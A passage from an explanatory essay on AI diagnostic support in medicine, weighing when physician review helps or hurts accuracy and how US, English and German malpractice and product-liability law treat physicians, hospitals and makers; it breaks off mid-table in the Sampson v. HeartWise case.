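This physician makes the weakest system more accurate and the other three less accurate. With the 98% system, a physician who corrected every error would still lower accuracy if she changed more than one in 49 right answers to wrong ones. When GPT-4 was right, Spitzer's radiologists gave a different answer at least 6% of the time, or about one time in 17.

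Both *c* and *r* would probably fall as the AI improved and physicians came to trust it more.

The orthopaedic study is a rough real example, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 was right in 36 of the 40 cases, or 90%. After seeing its advice, most of the senior physicians were right in one of the four cases it had missed, but at least half were wrong in four of the 36 it had solved. Counting a case as correct when most of them got it right, they improved from 23 correct cases to 33, still three fewer than the model alone. Majority counts hide differences between individuals, and these physicians were making their own diagnoses with advice rather than approving finished ones.

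Published "correction rates" are easy to mistake for *c*. In *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), for example, the correction rate is the share of specialists' own wrong first diagnoses that they corrected after seeing AI advice. Every specialist gained more from the advice than they lost by being misled, but this compares them with their own unaided performance. They could all have improved and still have done worse than the AI.

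*Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* points out that if a physician would do best by accepting every answer from the AI, it is hard to see why she should be involved at all, apart from ethical and legal reasons. But measures of accuracy count all errors equally, and some errors harm patients more than others.

### Fewer errors can still mean more harm

Suppose the four errors that the physician corrected were missed cancers, and the five right answers she changed to wrong ones were diagnoses of rashes that would clear up anyway. Her patients are better off with her 89 right answers than with the AI's 90. Another physician might correct six minor errors and dismiss two correct warnings of cancer. She would raise accuracy to 94%, but her patients could come to more harm.

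The formula can allow for this. If the errors she corrects would on average have done ten times as much harm as the ones she introduces, the ratio she needs is a tenth as large, falling from 49 to 4.9 for an AI with 98% accuracy. A physician who overrides the software only when it may have missed something dangerous could therefore be a worthwhile check on a very accurate system. To find out whether physicians do this, researchers would have to report *c* and *r* separately for severe errors.

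A physician can also do less damage by adding to the AI's plan instead of replacing part of it. If the AI suspects a thyroid problem in the man who is losing weight, his GP can order the thyroid test and add a blood count. She might then find his anaemia, and she can still find the thyroid problem if the AI was right.

Wu and colleagues found signs that combining plans in this way could work. In their randomised study, 101 US generalist physicians each wrote plans for six of the same 100 cases. They did better with GPT-5.4 than with conventional resources, but worse than leading models alone, and they left out many of GPT-5.4's sound suggestions. If they had added all its suggestions to their own plans, the combined plans would have outscored both their actual plans and GPT-5.4's answers.

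The researchers calculated the combined score afterwards, and no physician worked that way. The specialists who rated the actions considered only medical harm, so the score leaves out the cost of extra tests. But accepting all the advice avoids having to pick out the good advice, which the Nigerian health workers did only slightly better than chance.

### What happened when people and AI worked together

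*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from medicine and other fields, published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations. But they did worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI, by 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39).

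People and AI together did better than either alone, by 0.46, when the people were more accurate than the AI, but did worse than the AI alone, by 0.54, when the AI was more accurate.

Cabrera and colleagues ran one of the experiments behind this pattern. Their AI was right 73% of the time at both spotting fake hotel reviews and identifying birds. On the reviews, people scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI's help, which was less than the AI scored by itself. On the birds, people scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. To reach 90%, they must have answered correctly in at least 63% of the cases where the AI was wrong. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust themselves.

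The averages are mostly out of date, because few of the experiments could have used a model as capable as GPT-4. The effect of relative skill matters more today, because AI now outperforms physicians in many tests of diagnosis. People made the final decision in over 95% of the human–AI systems, so the analysis offers little evidence about other ways of dividing the work. Only three experiments gave people and AI separate parts of the task in advance, and their results were too uncertain to show whether that helps.

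Emanuel and colleagues rely on this meta-analysis and on Goh's 2024 trial, in which GPT-4 alone outscored the physicians who used it. Goh's trial is weak evidence about how well physicians review an AI's answers, because the physicians did not start from GPT-4's finished answer and some never gave it the full case. In the g-AMIE simulation, which is more relevant, physicians' edits made the AI's differential diagnosis worse more often than they improved it.

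Later reviews of medical studies give Emanuel and colleagues some support. HIFA's *Human-AI teaming in healthcare* describes an analysis of 52 clinical studies in which AI helped clinicians, especially junior ones, but the team rarely did better than both the clinician alone and the AI alone. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked only at LLMs in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* and found that clinicians with AI did not always do better than AI alone. Only two of the studies they reviewed had comparable data on accuracy, and the estimate was too imprecise to rule out either a large benefit or a large loss.

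Writing may be an exception. In *Physician-revised AI-generated drafts are associated with higher ratings of written explanations*, health professionals rated the medical validity of explanations of end-of-life care. An estimated 85.4% of physician-revised AI drafts earned a high score, compared with 64.6% of texts by physicians alone and 53.3% of unrevised AI drafts. Vaccaro and colleagues also found better results for creating content than for making decisions. A physician can improve part of a text and keep the rest, but replacing a correct diagnosis makes the whole answer wrong.

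Sumant Ranji, a hospital physician, argues in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD* that better scores on tasks such as diagnosis do not necessarily mean better care. He cites the Kenyan trial, where notes improved but treatment failures did not clearly fall. This is a good reason not to remove physicians just because an AI scores well on tests, but claims that physician review protects patients also need evidence from patient outcomes.

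### Careful checking uses up the time saved

The remaining premise is that the physician has time to check the AI's work. Suppose she needs ten minutes to work up a case herself and six to check the AI's version properly, including the transcript. Using the AI with careful review then saves four minutes. If her clinic allows one minute per file, using the AI saves nine minutes, but she can do little more than read the summary and approve it.

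When she approves this quickly, both *c* and *r* are close to zero, so the final accuracy is about the same as the AI's. But her signature leads the patient and the clinic to believe that someone has checked the diagnosis, so the clinic may skip other precautions, such as a follow-up call.

The evidence on time suggests that this conflict is real. Physicians in the 2025 management trial took longer with GPT-4, and the time saved with g-AMIE is uncertain. The Center for Technology and Behavioral Health, summarizing a Dartmouth study, reports that editing an AI-drafted reply to a patient's message can take longer than writing one from scratch.

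Software can also produce work that nobody needs. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) followed 75 health professionals in New York, who used 19.4% of the drafts. The system drafted a reply to every message, although 80% never received a response.

### Full review, selective review and audit

A clinic can have a physician review every case before the AI's answer takes effect, review only selected cases, or audit a sample afterwards. To see how the results can differ, suppose that in the invented example from earlier, the software marks 20 of the 100 cases as uncertain. It is right in 12 of these and in 78 of the other 80. The physician corrects errors and changes right answers to wrong ones at the same rates as before.

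| Arrangement | Cases reviewed before treatment | Errors corrected | Right answers spoiled | Right answers in the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 0 | 0 | 0 | 90 |
| Full review | 100 | 4 | 5 | 89 |
| Review of uncertain cases | 20 | 3.2 | 0.7 | 92.5 |
| Audit afterwards | 0 | 0 | 0 | 90 |

**Full review** is the only arrangement that gives the physician a chance to catch every error in time. It also gives her the most opportunities to override correct answers and takes the most work. Wu and colleagues argue that people cannot keep it up as AI systems produce more and more recommendations.

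**Selective review** does best in the table and takes a fifth of the physician's effort, because she reviews only the cases where the AI is weakest. But uncertain cases are often hard for her too. If she corrected 30% of the errors in that group but made 20% of the right answers wrong, the gain would disappear. The software also has to pick the right cases, and Wu and colleagues warn that models cannot reliably identify which of their answers are uncertain.

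A second AI could help select which cases a physician reviews. When Wu and colleagues had models review each other's advice, teams of models from different companies did better than models reviewing their own work, as long as a strong model made the final decision. A clinic could send cases to a physician when such models disagree, although this would miss errors the models share.

A clinic can also select cases for physician review by how dangerous they might be, for example by requiring review whenever a patient has unexplained weight loss, however confident the software is. This directs physicians to the cases where a correction matters most. The rule fails if the software never asks about weight. Narrow, routine tasks, such as the prescription renewals in Utah's AI pilot, are easier to separate out than a first visit for tiredness.

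Auditing past cases comes too late for many of the patients involved, but it can protect later ones. The auditor has time to read the whole record and may know what the patient turned out to have. However, a random audit can easily miss rare, severe errors. If one occurs in every 1,000 cases, a clinic with 10,000 cases will have about ten, and an audit of 500 cases chosen at random has only a 39% chance of including any of them. The clinic can improve its chances by also examining every late cancer diagnosis and unplanned admission, where serious errors are more likely to turn up.

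Selective review still needs some random auditing, because otherwise nobody checks the cases the software marked as safe. If the clinic also stores the AI's original answer with the physician's decision and the eventual diagnosis, it can estimate *p*, *c* and *r* for its own patients and see whether its reviewers are improving the AI's answers or making them worse.

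## When is a physician blamed for following or rejecting AI advice?

Under US law, a physician who gives the care a competent colleague would have given is usually safe from a negligence claim, whatever the AI advised. But in experiments, mock jurors judge a radiologist more harshly for missing something if an AI had flagged it. Courts have decided so few cases involving AI that nobody knows how closely real verdicts will match these experiments.

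### The four parts of a negligence claim

A patient who sues for negligence has to prove duty, breach, injury and causation, according to *Liability and Risk Management for Using AI Tools*, a slide presentation from NSO, a US provider of malpractice insurance. A GP's duty to her own patient is rarely in dispute. Breach means that she fell below the standard of care. For the 58-year-old man whose bowel cancer was diagnosed nine months late, the injury might be a more advanced tumour or a shorter life. Causation means that the breach caused that injury.

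Causation is often the hardest part to prove when a cancer diagnosis comes late. Suppose the man's cancer is now incurable, but prompt treatment would have given him a 70% chance of cure. This meets the usual test, because prompt treatment would "more likely than not" have saved him. If his chance would have been only 40%, he would probably have died of the cancer anyway and his claim may fail, although some US states compensate patients for the lost chance.

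If the man claimed that the GP should have used AI, he would also have to show that a chatbot would have pointed to bowel cancer and that she would then have ordered the right test. That is hard to prove because a chatbot's answers vary. A stored alert avoids this difficulty because it shows what the software flagged and when.

### How expert witnesses set the standard of care

In a US trial, each side usually hires physicians as expert witnesses to testify about what a competent physician would have done, and the jury decides whom to believe. The traditional benchmark is what physicians normally do. Some states have moved towards asking what a reasonable physician would do, as Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) note in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* The American Law Institute, whose summaries of the law influence many courts, moved in the same direction in May 2024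 with a new summary that gives more weight to reasonable care and evidence-based guidelines, according to Medical Economics' *The new malpractice frontier* (2025).

If courts judge physicians by customary practice, a patient has little basis for complaining that his GP didn't ask a chatbot for a differential diagnosis when most GPs don't. But if courts require reasonable care, his lawyers could argue that a check that takes a minute or two was worth making even though most physicians skip it.

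In England, by contrast, a judge decides these claims and the law defers more openly to professional opinion. Berz (2026), in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, explains the two leading cases. Under *Bolam* (1957), a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion accepts what she did, even if other doctors would have acted differently. *Bolitho* (1997) added that this opinion must have a logical basis, so a judge can reject a practice that experts defend but cannot justify. In one later case, the court scrutinized a failure to refer a patient for available tests because the possible harm was serious, though unlikely.

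English judges also rely increasingly on national clinical guidelines. Following them gives a GP strong evidence that she acted reasonably, and she needs to explain any departure from them. As long as the guidelines don't mention AI, a chatbot's suggestion carries much less weight than they do.

### Eight situations with the same two treatments

*Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence* (Price, Gerke and Cohen, 2019) is the standard analysis of how US law treats AI advice to physicians. In its example, an AI recommends a chemotherapy dose for a woman with ovarian cancer. There are eight possible situations, because the AI recommends either the standard dose or an unusual one, the advice is either right or wrong for her, and the physician either follows it or gives the other dose.

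| AI's advice | Right for this patient? | Physician's response | Result for the patient | Physician's likely legal position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose | Yes | Follows it | Good | No injury, no liability |
| Standard dose | Yes | Rejects it | Harm | Liable |
| Standard dose | No | Follows it | Harm | Not liable |
| Standard dose | No | Rejects it | Good | No injury, no liability |
| Unusual dose | Yes | Follows it | Good | No injury, no liability |
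| Unusual dose | Yes | Rejects it | Harm | Not liable |
| Unusual dose | No | Follows it | Harm | Liable |
| Unusual dose | No | Rejects it | Good | No injury, no liability |

Four of these patients are harmed. In each case, the physician is liable if she gave the unusual dose but not if she gave the standard one, whatever the AI advised.

This is why Price and colleagues concluded that the legally safest way to use AI was as a "confirmatory tool" for decisions the physician would have made anyway. Ridley, in *4 steps for physicians to influence AI legal issues*, quotes their warning that physicians who use it this way may reject advice that is better than ordinary practice.

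Suppose the AI recommends an unusual dose and the physician believes the advice has an 80% chance of being right. If she follows it, the patient has a 20% chance of harm, and she could be liable for any harm that occurs. If she gives the standard dose, she is legally safe, but the patient's chance of harm is 80%, four times as high.

The legal advice had changed little by October 2025, when Sara Gerke, one of the three authors, told Medical Economics (2025) that physicians were still safest using AI to confirm their own judgment.

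### If using AI becomes ordinary practice

Two rows of the table could change as physicians come to rely on AI. Physicians might gain a defence when they follow unusual advice that turns out to be wrong, and might lose their current defence when they reject unusual advice that turns out to be right.

HealthExec's *How to avoid malpractice suits stemming from AI utilization—or lack thereof* reports that Price and colleagues expected following AI advice to become a defence well before rejecting it became a fault. US courts commonly protect a physician who follows the practice of a respectable minority of the profession. Once such a minority follows AI advice on some question, a physician who did the same can rely on that rule. But the rule also protects physicians who keep to the older practice, until hardly any competent colleague still does. So there could be a long period in which either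 choice is defensible.

AI will probably become part of the standard of care task by task. Regulatory clearance and recommendations from professional societies can speed this up, but courts will mostly look at what competent physicians do. Gerke said in another interview with Medical Economics (2025) that AI was not yet part of the standard of care in late 2025 but might soon be. Judging by the British survey of January 2026, general practitioners still seem to use AI for diagnosis too rarely for it to count as custom. Using AI to look up a drug or a guideline may become customary sooner.

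Scholars disagree about whether accuracy alone could oblige a physician to follow AI. Michael Froomkin, Ian Kerr and Joelle Pineau argued in 2019 that once machines are demonstrably better at some kinds of diagnosis, malpractice law will require their use there. Berz argues that better accuracy isn't enough, because the legal standard depends on what a human decision-maker could reasonably understand and act on. A physician can't tell from a better average score whether the AI is right about the patient in front of her, and a tool with a high average can still perform worse for minority groups. In Berz's view, a duty to use or follow AI arises only when an institution has endorsed the tool and physicians have enough information about how it performs and how to interpret each output.

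Her condition about endorsement is persuasive for a chatbot on a GP's own phone, since nobody has checked how well it works for that GP's patients. Her condition about interpreting outputs is harder to defend. Physicians rely on blood analysers they could not explain, because someone has tested the machines. In the experiments with wrong AI advice, explanations often failed to help physicians notice the error. Measuring a tool's accuracy on a clinic's own patients would give a GP there a better reason to follow its advice than the tool's explanation would.

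### A missed bowel cancer in general practice

Fault is harder to judge for a missed cancer than for a chemotherapy dose, because a GP seldom chooses between just two options, one of them clearly standard. A GP doesn't breach her duty merely by getting the diagnosis wrong. Experts would discuss whether she asked the right questions, examined the patient, ordered suitable tests and arranged a follow-up visit.

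Suppose a 58-year-old man who has lost six kilograms sees his GP about tiredness. The AI attributes the tiredness to a thyroid problem and proposes a thyroid test and a review in three months, and the GP approves the plan. If experts agree that a competent GP would also have ordered a blood count, she has followed wrong advice that fell below the standard of care and is likely to be liable. The omission of his past anaemia from the AI's write-up would be a poor defence if a competent GP would have opened his record.

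In another version, the software flags the anaemia and possible bowel cancer. The GP thinks the man is grieving for his wife and asks him to return in six weeks. If the standard of care called for immediate tests, she has rejected advice that was standard and correct. This is probably her weakest position, because the alert also proves she had the information.

Now suppose the man had lost only two kilograms and had no anaemia on record. The AI still suggests a colonoscopy, but the GP decides to wait and weigh him again in a month. If the experts consider that reasonable, US law should protect her even though the AI was right. English law should protect her too if a responsible body of GPs would have waited and could give a logical reason. Mock-jury research gives her some reason to worry about how an American jury would judge her decision.

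### Few decisions from real courts

Mello and Guha (2024), in *Understanding Liability Risk from Healthcare AI*, found 51 cases about physical injury from AI or other software. Most involved faulty software, such as a system that a hospital had failed to update, according to *Malpractice Claims Involving AI Tools Are Emerging*. Some patients alleged that a physician was negligent in relying on software for decisions such as whether to screen them for a disease. Some of these patients alleged that the physician should have ignored a wrong recommendation.

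Such cases show that physicians have been sued even when they followed the software's advice. But much of the software was not AI, and an alert from a fixed rule is easier to check than an LLM's reading of a whole case. Stanford Health Policy's *Exploring Liability Risks of Using AI Tools in Patient Care* describes the courts' signals about AI itself as faint. The researchers worry that lawyers' stern warnings could keep hospitals from adopting tools that would help patients.

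*Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that in late 2026 experts still saw few precedents for how AI affects malpractice in a field like radiology. New lawsuits have appeared, but a prominent one, *Winters v. OpenAI*, concerns a patient who asked a chatbot directly. A Florida man alleges that ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed him (CBS News, *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims*). The law firm ArentFox Schiff, in its commentary *AI in Health Care*, expects the suit's legal theories to create risks for clinicians who use such tools too. However, the suit is against the maker, so it may never produce a ruling on when a physician should override AI.

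Malpractice claims involving AI diagnostic support are scarce, partly because the technology is new. Most malpractice cases also settle privately, and those that reach court can take years, as Penn State Health News' *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* (2026) explains. Researchers therefore use invented cases.

### When the AI saw it and the radiologist didn't

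The best-known experiment, by Michael Bernstein of Brown University and colleagues, appeared in *NEJM AI* in 2025. They gave 1,334 US adults a story about a radiologist being sued by a patient or family over a missed finding on a CT scan. In one version, the radiologist missed a brain bleed and the patient suffered irreversible brain damage. In the other, the radiologist missed a lung cancer and the patient died. According to 2 Minute Medicine's *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence*, participants answered a single yes/no question about whether the radiologist had met the duty of care to the patient. A "no" counted as siding with the patient.

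Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes five versions of each story. The control version didn't mention AI. In the other four, an AI had either flagged the abnormality or also missed it, and some participants received information about the AI's error rate.

When the AI had flagged the abnormality that the radiologist missed, 72.9% of participants sided with the patient in the brain-bleed story and 78.7% in the lung-cancer story. Fewer did so when the AI had missed it too. The radiologist made the same mistake in every version of a story, so the harsher judgement came from the AI having caught the abnormality. The two percentages don't measure the size of that effect, because many people would blame a radiologist for missing a brain bleed even if nobody had used AI.

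Fewer participants ruled against the radiologist when they knew the AI's error rate. This information could matter because an AI can be highly accurate overall even when most of its alarms are false. Suppose two of every 100 scans show a bleed, and the AI flags both, along with four healthy scans. It has classified 96 scans correctly, so a patient's lawyer can truthfully call it 96% accurate. But four of its six alarms were false, so a radiologist who doubts an alarm is usually right. The radiologist's lawyer would need reliable data on false alarms to show this to a jury.

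The same arithmetic applies in general practice, where serious disease is rare among people with vague symptoms. If only three in 100 of the patients for whom a chatbot lists bowel cancer turn out to have it, a GP who overrides the suggestion for all 100 will be right about 97 of them, but any lawsuit will come from one of the three whose cancer was missed.

### Looking twice

A second experiment by Bernstein's group, published in *Nature Health* in 2026, tested whether the radiologist's way of working changes the verdict. In the story, a radiologist again missed a brain bleed that an AI had flagged. This time the patient had a suspected stroke, and a clot-dissolving drug made the bleeding worse (AJMC, *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability*, 2026).

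Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports on a study in which 282 participants read about a radiologist who missed a bleed on a scan that an AI flagged. Half were told that the radiologist read the scan once, after the AI had flagged it. The others were told that the radiologist read it both before and after receiving the AI's result. Nearly 75% of participants found a breach of duty after the single reading, compared with 53% after the double reading. Given the sample size, a rough calculation puts the true reduction between 11 and 33 percentage points.

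AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?* suggests that jurors may see reading a scan twice as deliberate and reading it once as passive deference to the AI. But the radiologist in the study's story had overruled the AI, so "deference" fits badly. A simpler explanation is that two looks seem more careful than one. The study can't separate the effect of looking twice from the effect of looking before seeing the AI's answer, because no group read about a radiologist who looked twice, both times after the AI had flagged the scan.

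A GP could do the equivalent by writing down her own differential, reading the software's, and then reconsidering. In Everett's trial, physicians who committed to an answer first took about a minute longer per case and scored no higher. But a record of her own reasoning might help the GP in court by showing that she did more than approve or dismiss a suggestion. Even after a double reading, more than half of the mock jurors ruled against the radiologist.

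### Following advice about a chemotherapy dose

In March 2020, Tobia and colleagues tested Price's chemotherapy example on about 2,000 US adults. Participants rated the physician's decision from 1 to 7, with a higher score meaning that a reasonable physician could have made it. The unusual dose was five times the standard one, and the patient was harmed in every version. The researchers excluded about a third of the participants, mostly for failing comprehension checks.

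*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) repeated the study in 2023 and added German adults and physicians. In Germany, the court appoints an independent medical expert whose opinion is often decisive, so physicians' views may matter more there than the public's.

| Who gave the rating | Accepts standard advice | Rejects standard advice | Accepts unusual advice | Rejects unusual advice |
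|---|---|---|---|---|
| US adults, 2020 | 5.77 | 3.87 | 5.09 | 4.55 |
| US adults, 2023 | 5.45 | 4.74 | 5.16 | 5.03 |
| German adults, 2023 | 5.24 | 4.73 | 4.80 | 4.94 |
| German physicians, 2023–24 | 6.03 | 5.31 | 6.07 | 5.79 |

Unsurprisingly, every group gave its lowest rating to the physician who rejected standard advice and so went against both the AI and ordinary practice.

Under the traditional analysis, a physician who receives unusual advice risks liability by accepting it, but not by rejecting it and giving the standard dose. The ratings for unusual advice show no such advantage for rejecting it. US adults in 2020 rated acceptance somewhat higher, and in 2023 no group clearly preferred either choice. Tobia and colleagues conclude that malpractice law may be less of an obstacle to AI than lawyers feared.

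Hindsight may explain part of the pattern. The patient was always harmed, so the AI's advice was wrong whenever the physician accepted it and right whenever the physician rejected it. Participants may have blamed the physician for rejecting advice that would have saved the patient, and a real jury might do the same.

The penalty for rejecting standard advice also shrank, from 1.9 points among US adults in 2020 to 0.7 in 2023. Tacconelli and colleagues present their results as a successful replication, and the four versions did rank in the same order. But the smaller penalty is a reason not to treat any of these figures as fixed for jurors. The two studies recruited participants through different companies, which could explain some of the change.

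Average ratings in the chemotherapy studies were mostly above the middle of the scale, while most of Bernstein's participants ruled against a radiologist who had disagreed with the AI. People may forgive a choice between two treatments more readily than a failure to see something that was there. A GP's missed cancer could resemble the first if she considered cancer and decided to wait, or the second if she never thought of it.

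### From a survey answer to a verdict

Participants in these studies read a short text and answered alone, whereas a real jury hears experts from both sides and the judge's instructions, then deliberates. The defence's expert might explain why false alarms are common, and the patient's expert might make the missed finding look obvious. The experiments are therefore better evidence that AI findings affect blame than they are of how often physicians would lose in court.

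Most claims settle, so juries decide few of them. But Tobia and colleagues point out that lawyers negotiate settlements with a likely verdict in mind, so jurors' attitudes could still affect what patients receive. Nobody has measured whether an AI alert in the file raises settlement amounts.

The studies also begin after the patient has been harmed, whereas a physician's overall risk depends on how often that happens. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a GP without AI misses four cancers over several years, all four patients sue, and each has a 55% chance of winning. She can expect to lose about 2.2 cases. With AI, she misses two and both patients sue, but the software had flagged both cancers, so each patient has a 75% chance of winning. She can expect to lose 1.5 cases. Mock verdicts therefore can't establish that a physician is safer without AI, because AI can make each lawsuit harder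 to defend and still reduce her overall risk.

None of the mock-jury studies concerned a GP or an LLM. A radiology alert marks a spot on one image that jurors can look at, whereas a chatbot may list seven conditions with a paragraph on each, and the correct one may be fifth. Jurors might treat that as a weaker warning, or they might ask why the GP did not act on a correct diagnosis that was there in writing.

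### An "almost superhuman" expectation

Christopher Myers of Johns Hopkins and two co-authors argued in *JAMA Health Forum* in 2025 that AI can leave physicians with the impossible task of knowing exactly when to trust it. Hospitals introduce AI to reduce errors and fatigue, but physicians must then avoid relying on it too much, by following a wrong suggestion, or too little, by rejecting a right one. Myers calls this burden "immense, almost superhuman" in Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Rx* (2025).

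The argument rests partly on how people assign blame. They hold the physician responsible because she seems to control the technology, even if she had no part in designing or choosing it. Bettelheim, reporting on the article, writes that people consistently consider physicians more liable than AI vendors, health systems or regulators. Many physicians expect the same. *Radiologist burnout* cites a European survey of radiologists in which 41% thought the radiologist would take legal responsibility for a bad outcome from AI, and another 41% favoured sharing it with the manufacturer.

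The trials in which physicians followed wrong advice and rejected correct advice support Myers and colleagues. A physician who knows that a tool is right nine times in ten still doesn't know which cases it gets wrong.

The law requires a physician to take reasonable care, not to know whether the AI is right. A reasonable decision that turns out badly is not negligence. The superhuman expectation that she will know comes less from the law than from people who apply it when they already know that the AI was right. Clear expert evidence and accurate error rates could bring their judgement closer to the legal standard. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the American Medical Association went further and asked for laws to shield physicians when AI products harm patients.

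### Tests that protect the physician

A physician who is unsure when to override AI can protect herself by ordering whatever it suggests. This is defensive medicine, care provided mainly to avoid being sued. Bernstein fears that AI will lead to more of these defensive follow-up scans, raising costs and making patients more anxious. Two radiologists in Kim's aneurysm study already felt pressure to practice this way.

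GPs have the same worry. In a British survey, *Generative artificial intelligence in medicine*, one GP imagined a patient suing over "not doing a million tests that ChatGPT suggested".

GPs risk more legally by rejecting a suggestion to test than by following it. Suppose the software suggests a colonoscopy for 100 patients, three of whom have cancer. If the GP refers all of them, 97 have an unpleasant procedure that finds no cancer, and few of them will sue. The burden of these extra tests falls on the patients and whoever pays for the colonoscopies. If she refers none, three are diagnosed late and have a document showing that the software suggested the test.

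Some tests ordered after an AI alert are good care. If an accurate tool suggests cancer, the GP has reason to think cancer more likely, and this may justify a blood count that she would otherwise have skipped. The test is defensive if she reconsiders, is still convinced that the patient doesn't need it, and orders it only to have it on record. An outsider can rarely tell whether a test was defensive, so it will be hard to measure how much defensive testing AI causes. None of the mock-jury studies measured it, because they asked people to judge physicians and did not observe what physicians ordered.

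A cheap intermediate step often gives the GP most of the protection from blame. Ordering a blood count and booking a firm appointment in two weeks would show that she took the AI's suggestion seriously, without sending every such patient for a colonoscopy.

### What a record of the AI's advice can prove

The outcome of a lawsuit may depend on which records survive. Some hospitals permanently store AI findings with the images, according to *Radiologist burnout*. If a GP asks a chatbot questions on her own phone, the practice probably has no record of them, though the chatbot's provider may have the conversation.

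The software's alert log can help either side in a lawsuit, since it can prove whether the GP received a warning. If she overrode one, much depends on whether she wrote down why. A note such as "AI suggests bowel cancer; weight stable since last visit, no anaemia, recheck in four weeks" takes a few seconds to write and shows an expert witness how she reasoned. Without a note, she has to reconstruct her thinking years later, when the diagnosis is known.

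Missing records can count against the party that should have kept them. Berz argues that English courts can draw an adverse inference, meaning they assume that lost or withheld information would have hurt the party that controlled it. If a clinic deleted its alerts after a month, a judge might be more willing to believe that one of them had mentioned the anaemia. The same reasoning could apply to a maker that will not disclose how its system reached an answer.

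When alerts are frequent, a log that doesn't record which ones appeared on the screen can make a clinician look careless for ignoring alerts she never saw. Penda's software, for example, logged red alerts even for clinicians in the control group, who were never shown them. A log is fair evidence only if it records what the software displayed, when the clinician opened it, and what she had already written by then.

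Physicians who expect a lawyer to read the log may also change what they ask. Another GP in the British survey predicted that LLM output would appear in legal actions against doctors and encourage defensive medicine. A GP with that fear has a reason not to consult the chatbot when she is unsure, because its answer could later be used against her.

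## What do the maker and the hospital answer for?

A hospital usually answers for its employees' mistakes, and it may also answer for choosing or running an AI tool badly. The maker's liability depends more on where the patient lives. In the US, the maker can argue that its software isn't a product and that the physician made the decision. Neither argument will help it much in the European Union from 9 December 2026.

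### Three kinds of defect

US law on product liability, a maker's responsibility for defective products, recognises three kinds of defect. A *manufacturing defect* is a departure from the maker's own design, such as a loose bolt in one car. A *design defect* affects every copy, and in many states the injured person must show that a reasonable alternative design would have avoided the harm. A *warning defect* is a failure to tell users about a foreseeable risk. Claims about design and warnings depend largely on what was reasonable, so they resemble negligence claims.

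Suppose the AI's write-up leaves out the old anaemia of the 58-year-old man who is losing weight. He could allege a design defect if the maker designed the software to read only the last six months of blood results, and a warning defect if the maker knew that it often overlooked old results and didn't tell clinics. A manufacturing defect is harder to find in software, because every copy is normally identical.

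An LLM can give a wrong answer while running exactly as its maker designed it, so the man would have to show what a better design would have looked like. A correct answer to his case from a newer model would prove little, because that model may not have existed at the time.

### Why US courts hesitate over software

American courts developed product liability for physical objects. The American Law Institute's 1998 summary of the law defines a product as tangible property and counts other things as products only if people distribute and use them in a similar way.

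Courts have also been reluctant to impose this kind of liability for information. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people who had relied on a mushroom encyclopedia became so ill that they needed liver transplants. A federal appeals court held that the ideas in the book were not a product. But it accepted that aeronautical charts could be products, and suggested that software might be too if it fails to do its job.

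*Rodgers v. Christie* (2020) is closer to diagnosis. Judges in New Jersey used a risk score to help decide whom to release before trial. After someone they had released killed a man, the man's mother sued the score's developer. A federal appeals court held that the score was not a product under state law, partly because it consisted of information and recommendations. A differential diagnosis is also advice to a professional who makes the decision. Unlike the risk score, however, most diagnostic software is sold commercially.

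Some judges have since been more willing to treat AI as a product. In 2025, a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims proceed against Character.AI, which makes companion chatbots, but only where they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas it expressed. That distinction would be hard to apply to a missed diagnosis. Martin Hilbert, who studies algorithms in society, told Bettelheim that courts around the country are concluding that AI companies are responsible for what their systems do. There are still too few medical cases to say whether courts will treat diagnostic support the same way.

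### The physician as a defence

Even if its software counts as a product, the maker can use the physician's role as a defense. Under the *learned intermediary* doctrine, which most US states apply to prescription drugs and many medical devices, the maker has to warn the physician rather than the patient. The reasoning is that the physician knows the patient and can weigh the risk. If the maker gave her an adequate warning, or if a better one would not have changed her decision, the patient's warning claim usually fails.

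The doctrine gives a maker less protection against a claim that the design itself was defective. It also fits badly when the software talks to the patient directly, as in an AI interview before the visit.

A maker can also argue that the physician's carelessness caused the harm. This argument is weaker if her mistake was foreseeable. The trials in which physicians followed planted errors make it hard for a maker to claim that nobody could have expected over-reliance.

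### A heart-screening tool in Alabama

In May 2023, the Alabama Supreme Court considered a maker's responsibility for medical software in *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation, et al*. The facts come from the court's opinion, which the legal website Justia publishes.

HeartWise, a Texas company, licensed a heart-screening programme to clinics, including one that two family physicians owned in Albertville, Alabama. The clinic's staff ran up to 31 tests and sent the measurements to HeartWise. Employees there entered them into software, much simpler than an LLM, that labelled each result normal or abnormal according to set protocols. The report then went to the physician and the patient without any doctor at HeartWise checking it.

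Joshua Sampson, 29, visited the clinic in August 2015 because he wanted to know whether he had inherited the congenital heart defect that had killed his father at 56. One of the physicians read his ECG as normal. The software also rated the measurements from a limited heart ultrasound as normal, and the physician later testified that nobody had interpreted the ultrasound images before Sampson died. In September, a nurse practitioner went through the report with him and, according to his mother, told him in effect that he was healthy. He collapsed and died on 5 October. The autopsy found hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, a congenital disease of the heart muscle.

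His widow, Alicia Sampson, sued for wrongful death. The trial court ruled for all the defendants without a trial, and the Supreme Court reversed part of that ruling.

| Claim | Result on appeal | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
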